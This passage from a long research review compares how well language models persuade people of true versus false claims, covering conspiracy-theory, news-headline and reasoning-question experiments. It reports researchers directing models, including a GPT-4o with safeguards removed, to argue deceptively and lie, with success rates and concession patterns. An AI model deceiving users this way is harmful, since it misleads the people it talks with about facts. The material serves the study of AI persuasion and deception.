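If many participants had chosen conspiracy theories that are true, the bunking model would often have been arguing for the truth, and the comparison would mean little. Costello and colleagues checked the theories with an AI system that searches the web, which rated 91 percent of them false and 2 percent true. Mislabelled theories make a real truth advantage look smaller, because each one puts a true conclusion on the false side of the comparison. If a share *e* of the theories is true, and truth has the same effect throughout, the measured advantage is (1 − 2*e*) times the real one. Even if every theory not rated false were true, *e* would be 9 percent and the measured advantage would still be 82 percent of the real one. The automated check can make mistakes, particularly about secret events, but it would have to be wrong very often to hide a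 large truth advantage.

Well-known theories may also be unusually easy to refute. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that models can draw on plenty of debunking information about the classic theories. GPT-4o had that advantage when it argued against them, but was still no more persuasive than when it argued for them. Rand and others have since tested debunking in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and soon after the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, when much less was known. Those experiments did not have models argue for conspiracy theories, so they can't show whether models are more persuasive when promoting them than when debunking them if few facts are known.

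The participants in Studies 1 and 2 were undecided, which also limits the conclusion. Neither study tested whether a model could talk a firm sceptic into a theory, and a sceptic may be much harder to persuade than someone who starts at 55. Costello and colleagues leave this question for later work.

Studies 1 and 2 had no control group that talked about something unrelated. The researchers left it out because people in the control groups of earlier experiments had hardly changed their beliefs. Without such a group, any general drift in the ratings counts twice in the comparison. Suppose belief rises by one point just because people have spent time thinking about the theory. The measured effect of bunking is then one point too large and that of debunking one point too small, so the truth advantage measured as −1.5 in Study 1 would really be +0.5. The earlier control groups make a large drift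 unlikely, but many of those people already believed their theories, so a drift of a point or two among undecided people remains possible.

Finally, participants may have reported the beliefs they thought the researchers wanted. If this increased the shifts in both groups by the same amount, it would exaggerate the model's influence but not change the difference between bunking and debunking. It would distort the comparison only if it affected one group more. If participants assumed, for instance, that university researchers wanted them to reject conspiracy theories, the ratings would overstate the effect of debunking and therefore the truth advantage.

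Costello and colleagues reply that earlier research has found little sign of participants trying to please researchers in online experiments. They also point to Study 4, in which participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking lowered the share of people willing to post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points. Bunking with Claude or Grok raised the share willing to post in support by less than nine points, which was not quite statistically significant, and bunking with Gemini produced no detectable change. If participants had merely been trying to please the researchers, they argue, bunking should have changed their posts as much as it changed their stated beliefs.

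That argument assumes that participants felt the same pressure on both questions. They may have found it easier to give an agreeable rating in private than to say they would publicly support a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over what they share because spreading false claims can damage their reputation. Whatever the reason, the posts show a clear truth advantage, while the average belief ratings for the same conversations show no consistent advantage.

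## Honest and deceptive written explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion without the conversations used in the quiz and conspiracy theory experiments. Participants read a short written explanation of why a news headline was true or false, but could not question the model. The deceptive explanations changed their beliefs more than the honest ones.

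In the experiment, 589 participants in the United States gave 11,780 ratings. The team's earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), covered 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings because it also included people who judged trivia statements. The published version focuses on headlines, and its main estimates for them are the same as the preprint's.

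### How the experiment worked

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, generated the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". An explanation was honest if it supported the correct verdict and deceptive if it supported the incorrect one. The researchers ranked the results automatically, checked them by hand, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines, 17 of them true and 11 false.

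One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation gave the verdict FALSE and included the organisation's statement that it had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one gave the verdict TRUE and described a bus tour to publicise an abortion campaign. One true headline was that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force. The honest explanation gave the verdict TRUE and mentioned the new office the bill would set up, while the deceptive one gave the verdict FALSE and included the claim that the House had not even considered such a bill.

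Each participant rated 20 headlines on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, they saw the AI system's verdict and could then revise their rating. On average, half the verdicts were deceptive, which participants learned only at the end. The researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see explanations with the verdicts and 289 to see only the verdicts.

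### How far the explanations moved people

The researchers scored belief change as the absolute difference between a person's two ratings of a headline. For false headlines, honest explanations changed ratings by 0.39 points and deceptive ones by 0.68 (*p* = 0.003 for the difference). For true headlines, honest explanations changed ratings by 0.54 points and deceptive ones by 0.94 (*p* < 0.0001). The researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

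An absolute difference doesn't show direction, so it also counts people who read that a headline was true and then believed it less. This seems to have been rare, because the two changes for each kind of headline nearly add up to the gap between the final ratings, as they would if everyone had moved toward the verdict they saw. The final ratings also make it possible to estimate people's initial ratings.

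| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the verdict (estimate) | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Rating after an honest explanation | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Rating after a deceptive explanation | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Change from an honest explanation | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Change from a deceptive explanation | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Truth advantage | −0.29 | −0.40 |

Before seeing a verdict, people rated true headlines about 1.3 points higher than false ones. Honest explanations widened that gap to 2.2 points. After deceptive explanations, people rated the false headlines about 0.3 points higher than the true ones.

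As in the quiz experiment, the result depends partly on the scale. False headlines started at about 2.0, so an honest explanation could lower the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by three. On these headlines, honest explanations moved ratings roughly 40 percent of the possible distance, and deceptive ones a little over 20 percent. True headlines started much closer to the middle of the scale. For them, honest explanations moved ratings about 30 percent of the possible distance and deceptive ones about 40 percent, so deception had the larger effect both in points and as a share of the possible change.

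### Most of the effect came from the verdict

People who saw a verdict with no explanation also changed their ratings considerably. They rated false headlines 0.71 points higher after a deceptive verdict than after an honest one, and true headlines 1.01 points lower. With explanations, the gaps were 1.03 and 1.41 points. The gaps between honest and deceptive feedback were therefore about 70 percent as large when the AI system gave no reasons as when it did.

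Adding an explanation to a deceptive verdict moved ratings about another 0.25 points in the wrong direction for both true and false headlines. Danry and colleagues report larger falls for true headlines, with 1.72 points from deceptive verdicts and a further 0.72 from deceptive explanations. These figures are interaction terms from a regression, which measure how much the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. Combining them with the other terms gives falls for true headlines of 1.01 points from verdicts and 0.25 from explanations.

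Explanations made no detectable difference for trivia. In the 2024 preprint, about 600 other people judged statements such as "Monaco is the smallest country in the world". After a deceptive verdict with no explanation, they rated false statements 3.5 on average and true ones 2.4, and adding a deceptive explanation had no significant further effect. The researchers suggest that people need less persuading when little is at stake. People may also have known so little about the trivia that they accepted the verdict.

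### Does it matter whether the explanation is logical?

The researchers classified an explanation as logically valid if the verdict would have to be correct whenever the explanation was true. The deceptive explanation of the Planned Parenthood headline is invalid, because an organisation can run a bus tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". The one for the Florida House headline is valid but false.

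For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations were less persuasive than valid ones, by 0.35 points (*p* = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot logical flaws could help protect them. In their regression, belief in a false headline is more than half a point higher after an invalid deceptive explanation than after an invalid honest one, which does not support their statement that they found no effect of invalid deceptive explanations on false headlines.

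The evidence that people resist deceptive explanations with invalid logic is also thin. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so valid and invalid explanations were compared across different headlines. Four false headlines had valid deceptive explanations and seven had invalid ones. The valid group includes a story that Elon Musk had offered to buy and delete Facebook, while the invalid group includes a story that former vice-president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. People may have resisted the Cheney story because it was absurd, regardless of how good the argument was. A better test would give each headline both a valid and an invalid deceptive explanation and randomly assign readers to one of them.

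A later analysis in the 2024 preprint used GPT-4 to estimate how much the public would think each claim in a deceptive explanation supported the verdict, and how likely people were to think the claim true. Explanations with higher scores for support were more persuasive, but scores for apparent truth made no significant difference. This is consistent with the validity result, but has similar weaknesses, since the scores came from a model and the comparison was again between different headlines.

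### Reasoning style, trust and knowledge

Participants took a short cognitive reflection test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer that people can avoid by stopping to think. Earlier research had linked high scores to better recognition of fake news. In this experiment, scores did not significantly predict how people responded to deceptive verdicts, with or without explanations. This result is also some evidence against the idea that readers resisted invalid explanations by noticing the flaw, since more reflective readers should have noticed it more often.

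People who trusted the AI system more were more easily misled by deceptive verdicts given without an explanation, but trust did not significantly change how much an explanation added to the effect. The researchers measured trust after the task, so it could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause. Someone who had accepted most of the verdicts would have had reason to rate the system as trustworthy.

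Danry and colleagues also report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic might be more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines. This is another interaction term. In general, people who rated their knowledge higher believed false headlines slightly less, but this difference almost disappeared when they read a deceptive explanation.

### Why deception might have won here

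Deceptive verdicts contradict what readers already think more often than honest ones do. Someone who doubts that Cheney was hanged learns little from the verdict FALSE but may be startled by TRUE. If surprise matters, deceptive verdicts should change ratings more than honest ones even without explanations, and they did. Assuming that both groups started from the same ratings, honest verdicts alone moved ratings by about 0.3 points on false headlines and deceptive ones by about 0.4. On true headlines, the changes were about 0.35 and 0.65. By this rough estimate, around two-fifths of deception's lead on false headlines and three-quarters of its lead on true ones appeared without any explanation from GPT-3, so skilful lying can't account for that part.

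The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations benefit from the novelty and emotional content that help fake news spread. This fits explanations that call a false, sensational headline true, but less well the larger advantage that deceptive explanations had on true headlines, where they often just denied that something had happened.

The headlines' prior plausibility could account for much of the result on false headlines, because honest explanations had so little room to change readers' ratings. It is a weaker explanation for true headlines, which readers first rated near the middle of the scale on average. But that average may combine headlines that people were fairly sure about with others that they doubted. It is also hard to tell whether ratings changed because the verdict was surprising or because they had more room to change, since both surprise and room increase with the distance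 between the verdict and the reader's first rating.

The individual ratings could settle more of this than the published averages. One could compare honest and deceptive verdicts that differed from the reader's view by the same amount, much as Jones and colleagues do with disagreement trials. One could also keep only first ratings between 2 and 4, the equivalent of the 25-to-75 range in the conspiracy experiments. If deceptive explanations no longer had the larger effect among these undecided readers, the results for news headlines would largely agree with those from conversations. Danry and colleagues made their data public but report neither analysis.

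GPT-3's honest explanations were also flawed. In explaining a headline about President Biden's falling approval ratings, it called him the vice-president. When arguing honestly against a claim about Michelle Obama's ambitions, it began by calling the matter disputed. The researchers classified half of the honest explanations and half of the deceptive ones as logically invalid, but a more factually accurate model might have produced stronger honest explanations.

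The data can't show whether deceptive explanations were more persuasive because readers couldn't ask questions, since nobody in the experiment could ask any and the conversational studies used different models, topics and participants. Conversation could make deception more or less persuasive, because a reader can challenge a weak claim but the model can answer the challenge. Testing this would require the same model to argue for the same verdicts both in a fixed text and in a conversation.

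### Earlier studies, and what later work changed

The team's pilot is a reason to be cautious about the deception advantage. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest* (2022), 128 people judged 14 headlines, with accuracy scored from 0 to 100 percent. On true headlines, honest explanations raised accuracy from 53 to 84 percent, while deceptive ones lowered it to 42 percent. On false headlines, accuracy rose from 63 to 79 percent with honest explanations and fell to 26 percent with deceptive ones.

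In the pilot, honest and deceptive explanations changed accuracy by almost the same amount, about 24 points, averaged over true and false headlines. But honest explanations had a much larger effect than deceptive ones on true headlines, the opposite of what the bigger experiment found. The method was similar and the explanations again came from GPT-3, so the choice of headlines may have strongly influenced which kind of explanation had the larger effect. Telling some pilot participants that the explanations came from a human fact-checker made no significant difference to their accuracy.

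Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people whether tweets about subjects such as vaccines and climate change were accurate. People accepted 84 percent of GPT-3's accurate tweets, compared with 72 percent of those by Twitter users. They also accepted 11 percent of GPT-3's false tweets and 8 percent of the users' false ones. GPT-3 was therefore better than the human writers at both informing and misinforming people, with the larger gain in informing. The researchers did not measure what people believed beforehand, so the gap between 84 and 11 percent does not show that accurate tweets were more persuasive than false ones.

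A model can also mislead people without being told to. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check claims using either a search engine or a language model that assessed each claim and explained its assessment. The workers relied too heavily on the model when its explanation was wrong. The researchers concluded that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages.

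Later experiments used conversations instead of these short texts, and far more capable models than GPT-3. Danry and colleagues expected that newer models could produce much more persuasive deceptive explanations. But Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truthful or deceptive persuasion in conversations with newer models, so the advantage deception had with these headlines has not held generally.

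## When arguing for the truth gives an edge

Unlike the experiments described so far, four that Jones and colleagues posted in November 2026 compared how truthful and deceptive persuasion work on people who are sure of an answer and people who are not. Using reasoning questions, they found that the model persuaded unsure people of wrong answers about as often as right ones. It did better arguing for the truth when people were confident, mostly because confident people who were right were harder to persuade.

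### How the four experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Half the questions were about physics, and the rest covered logic, probability and general facts. One was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. (It falls, because the rock pushes aside more water while the canoe is carrying it than it does on the bottom.) Another was whether 0.999…, with the nines going on forever, equals 1, which it does.

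Many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer. In Experiment 1, participants got 49 percent right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing. Even when they were at least 90 percent confident, 45 percent of their answers were wrong.

The researchers then chose five of each participant's questions, which the participant discussed one at a time with an adviser over text chat. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The participants' instructions called it "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct. Conversations could last up to five minutes, but in Experiment 1 they averaged a little over one minute and about six messages. Afterwards, participants answered the question again and gave a new confidence rating. They earned nothing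 extra for correct answers.

The experiments mainly tested whether people learn to rely less on an adviser that keeps getting things wrong, so the first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the correct answer all four times, an unhelpful one never did, and a mixed one did so twice. The adviser supported the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and opposed it in the other two. In the fifth and final conversation, the adviser always opposed the participant's original answer.

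Experiments 1 to 3 included 120, 128 and 420 undergraduates at one American university. Experiment 4 included 263 American adults recruited online. Of these, 140 talked with GPT-5 and 123 talked with another participant assigned to be the persuader.

### Which conversations allow a fair test

Comparing all arguments for right answers with all arguments for wrong ones would be misleading. In the fourth conversation, a helpful adviser argues for the truth after already doing so three times, while an unhelpful adviser argues for a falsehood after arguing for three others. If people follow the helpful adviser more often, the reason could be that true answers are easier to defend or that the adviser has earned their trust.

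The first conversation avoids this problem because the adviser has no track record yet. So does the final conversation in Experiments 1, 2 and 4, where the adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, regardless of what it had done before. The final conversation in Experiment 3 can't be used for this comparison because the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

Jones and colleagues also restrict these tests to disagreement trials. When a question has only two answers, an adviser who opposes a right answer must argue for the wrong one. Truthful persuasion is therefore tested only on people who started out wrong, and deceptive persuasion only on people who started out right. The truth advantage is the difference in how readily these two groups switch, so it depends on what people already know as well as on how good the arguments are.

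It also gives the truth advantage a simple meaning. Suppose that half of the participants start with the right answer, as the researchers arranged. If a share *T* of those who are wrong switch to the right answer, and a share *F* of those who are right switch to the wrong one, the share who are right afterwards is:

½*T* + ½(1 − *F*) = ½ + ½(*T* − *F*)

The gain in accuracy is half the truth advantage. An adviser that persuades 90 percent of people, whether it argues for the true answer or a false one, changes nearly everyone's answer but leaves the group's accuracy unchanged.

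### No edge when people were unsure

For the final conversation in Experiment 1, the researchers chose questions that participants had answered with little confidence, 21 percent on average. The model persuaded 76 percent of people when it argued for the right answer and 82 percent when it argued for the wrong one. The researchers had predicted a truth advantage, but the difference was 6 points in the other direction and not statistically significant (*p* = .46). Confidence moved 29 points toward right answers and 37 points toward wrong ones, a difference that was also not significant (*p* = .22).

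Accuracy fell from 51 percent before the conversation to 47 percent after it, as the formula would predict. Average confidence in the answer rose from 21 to 76 percent over the same few minutes. Claude had a similar effect in the quiz by Liu and colleagues.

Experiment 1 had only 120 final conversations, so it could have missed a modest truth advantage. A rough calculation from the reported statistics for confidence gives a range from about 20 points in favour of falsehood to about 5 points in favour of truth. Experiment 2, which used the same procedure but never told participants the correct answers, makes a large advantage less likely. Average confidence before the final conversation was 23 percent, and truth again had no detectable advantage, either in how many people switched (*p* = .51) or in how far their confidence moved (*p* = .98).

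### An edge when people were confident

Experiment 4 used questions that participants had answered with high confidence (90 percent on average in the final conversation). Jones and colleagues again predicted a truth advantage, and this time they found one. Arguments for right answers succeeded significantly more often than arguments for wrong ones across GPT-5 and the human persuaders (*p* = .002).

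| Final conversation | Initial confidence | Persuaded of the right answer | Persuaded of the wrong answer | Truth advantage | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, GPT-4.5 | 21% | 76% | 82% | −6 | .46 |
| Experiment 4, GPT-5 | 90% | 78% | 63% | +15 | .06 |
| Experiment 4, human persuaders | 90% | 65% | 33% | +32 | .001 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that arguing for the truth can give an edge, because the researchers specified the test in advance and the persuader's track record did not determine which side it argued. The contrast with Experiment 1 is weaker evidence that confidence was the reason, because the researchers also changed the model, replaced students with older adults, and dropped six questions on which the earlier model had often abandoned its assigned answer.

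Even though arguing for the truth gives an edge, GPT-5 persuaded 63 percent of people to give up a correct answer they had been about 90 percent sure of. Under Jones and colleagues' chance baseline, about 5 percent of people that confident would switch without persuasion.

### Is the edge larger for human persuaders?

In Experiment 4, the truth advantage was statistically significant for human persuaders but only marginal for GPT-5. This does not establish that telling the truth helps people more than it helps models, because a significant result and a nonsignificant one may still be statistically indistinguishable. A post on a statistics blog, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), illustrates this with two identical experiments that yield *p*-values of .2 and .005. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and call the second strong evidence, yet the difference between the two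 estimates is only about 1.1 standard errors, which often occurs by chance.

Jones and colleagues directly compared the truth advantages of human persuaders and GPT-5 and found no significant difference (*p* = .27). A test based on changes in confidence came closer to significance (*p* = .078). Their results are consistent with a human advantage anywhere from slightly smaller to much larger than GPT-5's. The estimated human advantage is about twice GPT-5's in percentage points, but only about one and a half times as large in log-odds (1.28 versus 0.86).

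If the difference is real, the human persuaders would have left people better informed than GPT-5, because they failed more often when they were arguing for something false. GPT-5 was the stronger persuader, succeeding in 83 percent of all conversations compared with 65 percent for humans. But by the formula above, about 66 percent of people were right after their final conversation with a human persuader, and only about 58 percent after one with GPT-5.

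Jones and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that people may struggle, mentally or socially, to make a good case for something they know to be false. Human persuaders had answered the same questions themselves before the researchers assigned them a side. When they defended their original answer, they succeeded 56 percent of the time if it was right and 43 percent if it was wrong. When they argued against their original answer, they succeeded 74 percent of the time if the assigned answer was right and 26 percent if it was wrong.

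That would explain the 26 percent but not the 74. Persuaders in both cases were defending an answer they had originally rejected, so if that were generally difficult, both figures should have been lower. Some persuaders may have realized that their assigned answer was correct while preparing their case. The questions may also have differed, since a question that persuader and participant both answered correctly on their own is probably one where the wrong answer is hard to defend. The groups are small, and the statistical test for this pattern fell just short of significance in the final conversations (*p* = .051).

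A different problem with the model results is that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could answer these questions correctly, so the true answer was also the one they would have given without an assigned side. Jones and colleagues point out that a model may be more persuasive when it argues for the answer it already favours. If so, the advantage would disappear or reverse on questions the model gets wrong, or where its developer has trained it to favour a false answer. The human results are some evidence against this explanation, since human persuaders did well when arguing for correct answers that they had not initially believed. Testing it on models would require questions that they reliably get wrong.

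### How the edge grows with confidence

Each of these tests used a small number of conversations, so Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which the model opposed the participant's answer. These were all such first conversations with a model in the four experiments and all such final conversations in Experiments 1, 2 and 4. The models persuaded 81 percent of people when arguing for the right answer and 71 percent when arguing for the wrong one (*p* = .011).

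The researchers then estimated how the truth advantage varied with the participant's initial confidence. The figures below are predictions from their statistical model.

| Initial confidence | People who were wrong, persuaded of the right answer | People who were right, persuaded of the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

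When people were right and the model argued for a false answer, raising their initial confidence from 50 to 90 percent lowered the predicted rate of persuasion by 22 points. When people were wrong and the model argued for the truth, the same increase lowered the rate by only 6 points, a decline too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = .105). The truth advantage thus comes almost entirely from confident, correct people, who are harder to persuade of something false.

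Differences in what people's confidence is based on explain this pattern better than stubbornness, which would make people hold on to wrong answers as firmly as right ones. Someone who is sure of a right answer often understands why it is right and can notice when the model's argument goes wrong, while someone who is sure of a wrong answer may be relying on an intuition that a good argument can show to be mistaken. People with low confidence know too little to check any argument, so they go along with whichever one they hear.

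Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, note that some people choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question at random, and that these people would probably have low confidence and could hardly be expected to explain the answer to anyone else. By the same reasoning, they would have no particular defence against a bad argument. In Experiment 1, where people were only 21 percent confident, many of those who started with the right answer had probably guessed it. They would have known no more than the people who guessed wrong, so the two groups had little reason to respond differently.

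This also fits the conspiracy experiments in which Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for arguing the truth among undecided people. True claims may have stronger evidence, but that seems to help only if the listener knows enough to recognise it, at least when the persuader is free to invent evidence for false claims.

A 17-point advantage for the truth can raise accuracy only slightly. About 55 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were right. If a model argued against all of these answers and persuaded people at the rates in the bottom row of the table, it would change about two-thirds of the answers, and the share of right answers would rise from 55 percent to about 57.

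### Conversation compared with a bare answer

Experiment 3 tested whether the edge depends on the argument or just on the answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to talk with GPT-4.5 as before. Others saw only a "hint", a single message naming what the model claimed was the correct answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply.

True hints worked no better than false ones, although they should have if right answers simply look more plausible once someone points them out. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, those who received a hint against their original answer in the first four rounds switched 25 percent of the time when the hint was true and 32 percent when it was false. In conversations, the corresponding figures were 81 and 48 percent. The advantage of true answers over false ones was much larger in conversations than with hints (*p* < .001).

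Discussing an answer with the model, rather than simply reading it, raised the persuasion rate by 56 points for right answers and 16 points for wrong ones. Conversation therefore did not protect people against deception, even in the experiment that showed the benefit of argument most clearly.

This comparison covers all of the first four rounds, in which a given adviser was either always right or always wrong, so trust in the adviser could have contributed to the gap. The first and final conversations avoid this weakness. Jones and colleagues think trust is unlikely to have contributed, because it should have carried over to the final conversation and it didn't. The researchers told some participants the correct answer after each of the first four conversations and gave the others no such feedback. Among those without feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded 38 percent of people in the final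 conversation and the unhelpful one 48 percent.

Earlier research on human discussion suggests a similar advantage. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the surprising correct answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss the problem, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

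Jones and colleagues conclude that the truth advantage appears only in conversation, but their experiment can't separate the effect of interaction from that of argument, because a hint has neither. An experiment by Trouche and colleagues suggests that argument may be enough. They gave 42 students in Paris the three problems of the standard cognitive reflection test, including one about a bat and ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 is the tempting answer. Each student then read a short argument that an earlier participant had given for one of the answers. Students with a wrong answer switched 45 percent of the time after reading an argument for the right one. No student with the right answer switched after reading an argument for a wrong one.

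Those students could not ask questions, yet the truth advantage was larger than in any of the experiments with language models. Two differences probably helped. Students had to produce their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so those who were right had usually understood the problem. The arguments for wrong answers also came from ordinary people repeating a common mistake, rather than from a persuader inventing whatever might work. Written arguments do not always favor the truth, however, since deceptive explanations had a larger effect than honest ones in the news experiment by Danry and colleagues.

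Experiment 3 could have tested whether being able to reply matters by adding a third group that read an argument from the model but could not respond.

### Mixed results in first conversations

If people's confidence gives truthful arguments an advantage, that advantage should appear in the first conversation, before the adviser has any track record. People were about 90 percent confident, on average, on the questions discussed in first conversations. Pooled over the four experiments, the models persuaded 82 percent of people when arguing for the right answer and 60 percent when arguing for the wrong one (*p* = .002), though the results were less consistent across the individual experiments.

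| First conversation with GPT-4.5 | Persuaded of the right answer | Persuaded of the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 81% | 61% | +20 |
| Experiment 2 | 88% | 54% | +34 |
| Experiment 3, feedback group | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Experiment 3, no-feedback group | 65% | 59% | +6 |

The advantage was significant in Experiment 2 (*p* = .040), marginal in Experiment 1 (*p* = .083), and undetectable in the no-feedback group of Experiment 3 (*p* = .73). The feedback group had its first conversation before receiving any feedback, so its result is equally relevant, and it suggests a somewhat larger advantage than the no-feedback group alone. Each group had so few disagreements that these results conflict less than they seem to. A rough interval for the no-feedback group includes an advantage as large as the combined estimate from Experiments 1 and 2.

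Small samples may not explain another inconsistency so easily. In Experiment 2, the truth advantage did not grow over the first four conversations. Jones and colleagues used this as evidence that the advantage came from the truth of the answers and not from trust, which should build up over time. But in the no-feedback group of Experiment 3, the advantage did grow (*p* = .006). People may have slowly formed an impression of whether the adviser made sense, even without being told who was right. If so, the impression had no effect in the final conversation, so neither explanation accounts for all the results.

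### How much the finding can bear

Jones and colleagues describe the pooled analysis as exploratory. They looked for the link with confidence after Experiments 1 and 2 had shown a truth advantage in the first conversations, when people were confident, but not in the final ones, when they weren't. The pooled estimate includes those same conversations. The pattern also appeared in first conversations alone (*p* = .028), so it isn't only a difference between first and final conversations. It was weaker in final conversations alone (*p* = .083).

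The researchers also did not assign participants' levels of confidence. The questions people feel sure about differ from those they don't, and some false answers are harder to defend than others. The statistical model allowed for participants being easier to persuade on some questions than on others, but it did not allow the truth advantage to vary by question, and that advantage varied widely. Most questions showed a positive truth advantage, but a few showed the reverse, including the one about 0.999…, where the wrong answer was easier to defend.

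Thirty questions are not many to generalise from, and the method of choosing them concentrated the evidence further. Two questions accounted for almost a third of the final conversations in Experiment 1: whether both coasts of Ireland are visible from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, and how long someone living on the Moon would wait for the Earth to set. The finding that arguing for the truth gave no advantage with unsure people therefore depends partly on a few questions that hardly anyone had thought about before. A stronger test would use a large set of questions, randomly assign each participant to discuss one they were sure of or one they were unsure of, and use the same model throughout.

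Most of the pooled conversations involved students in their early twenties, who had no money at stake. Experiment 4 also found the advantage in an older sample, although the result for GPT-5 alone was marginal. None of the questions concerned politics, morality or other topics that people might see as part of their identity. Someone can be confident about a political belief because they understand the subject or because their friends agree with them, and only understanding would be expected to help them spot a bad argument.

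The last complication is that GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up its assigned answer during the conversation, almost always when that answer was wrong. These concessions count as failures of deceptive persuasion and so add to the truth advantage, even though a model that stuck to its instructions might have succeeded. When Jones and colleagues removed the 12 conversations with concessions, out of 677, the models' success rate for wrong answers rose from 71 to 73 percent, and the overall truth advantage was no longer statistically significant (*p* = .053). The link with confidence became stronger (*p* < .001).

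Removing these conversations can bias the comparison, however. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers distort their estimates when they drop cases because of something the experiment may have influenced. A model arguing for a wrong answer may concede because the participant understands the question well and won't back down. Dropping that conversation removes one of the participants hardest to deceive, while equally stubborn participants who heard arguments for the right answer stay in the data.

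Jones and colleagues therefore treat the estimate without concessions as a lower bound on the advantage against a persuader that never gives in. Leaving out the 12 conversations assumes that such a persuader would have misled these participants as often as the others, and gives a truth advantage of about 8 points. Keeping the conversations in unchanged assumes that it would almost never have misled these participants, and gives an advantage of about 10 points. So the choice affects the size of the effect far less than the change in its *p*-value suggests.

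## What models say for the false side, and what an accuracy instruction changes

Most of the models in these experiments argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. They usually made more false claims when defending a false conclusion than when defending a true one. Telling a model to use only accurate claims made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

### Whether models accept the false side

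In Study 1 by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o with its safeguards removed tried to persuade people of the assigned side in 97 percent of bunking conversations and 98 percent of debunking conversations. These figures come from another language model, which read the conversation, the assigned goal and the persuader's reply, and classified whether the reply tried to move the participant toward the goal. Refusals, neutral summaries and arguments for the opposite side counted as no attempt. In earlier tests, that model's classifications had matched human ones 84 percent of the time.

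The researchers counted only the first reply in each conversation, because later replies also depend on what the participant says. The figures therefore measure how often GPT-4o began by arguing for its assigned side, but not whether it later changed its position.

Jones and colleagues looked for such reversals across whole conversations. They instructed the model not to change its answer under any circumstances. It still conceded in 8.0 percent of the conversations where it argued for a wrong answer, but in only 1 of the 1,467 where it argued for a right one.

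Counting concessions misses some failures, because a model that never argues for its assigned answer has nothing to concede. In a separate check, the models failed to argue for their assigned answer in 5.4 percent of conversations when it was wrong and 1.5 percent when it was right. Only about a third of these cases also counted as concessions.

### Falsehoods that are hard to defend

Almost half of the models' concessions came from a single question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When is the jar half full? The correct answer is day 9, one doubling before the jar is full, but day 5 is tempting because it is half of ten. A model arguing for day 5 has to explain why the starter, if it half fills the jar that day and then doubles, doesn't fill it on day 6. GPT-4.5 conceded in 54 percent of the conversations where it had to defend day 5.

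At the other extreme, 11 of the 30 questions produced no concessions. Some falsehoods are easier to defend because no quick calculation contradicts them. Conspiracy theories are probably among them, since a believer can usually explain missing evidence by saying someone hid it.

Participants' resistance also affected how often the model conceded when arguing for a wrong answer. It conceded in 11.0 percent of conversations with people who initially disagreed and 2.6 percent of those with people who initially agreed. But about a fifth of all concessions came in the model's first message, before the participant had much chance to object. In 14 of 119 cases, the model corrected someone who had already accepted the false answer.

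Concessions rose over the session, from 1.9 percent of false-side conversations in the first round to 13.3 percent in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that the model may have followed its instructions less closely as the text it had to process grew longer. Part of the increase comes from the design of Experiment 3, in which the last conversation always involved a wrong answer and a participant who was confident of the right one, a combination that made concessions more likely.

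GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations. The researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most concessions, including the sourdough one. But GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 percent of false-side conversations on the remaining questions, so the change of model probably accounts for much of the difference. Human persuaders given the same questions as GPT-5 conceded in 6.4 percent of their conversations, often in their first message.

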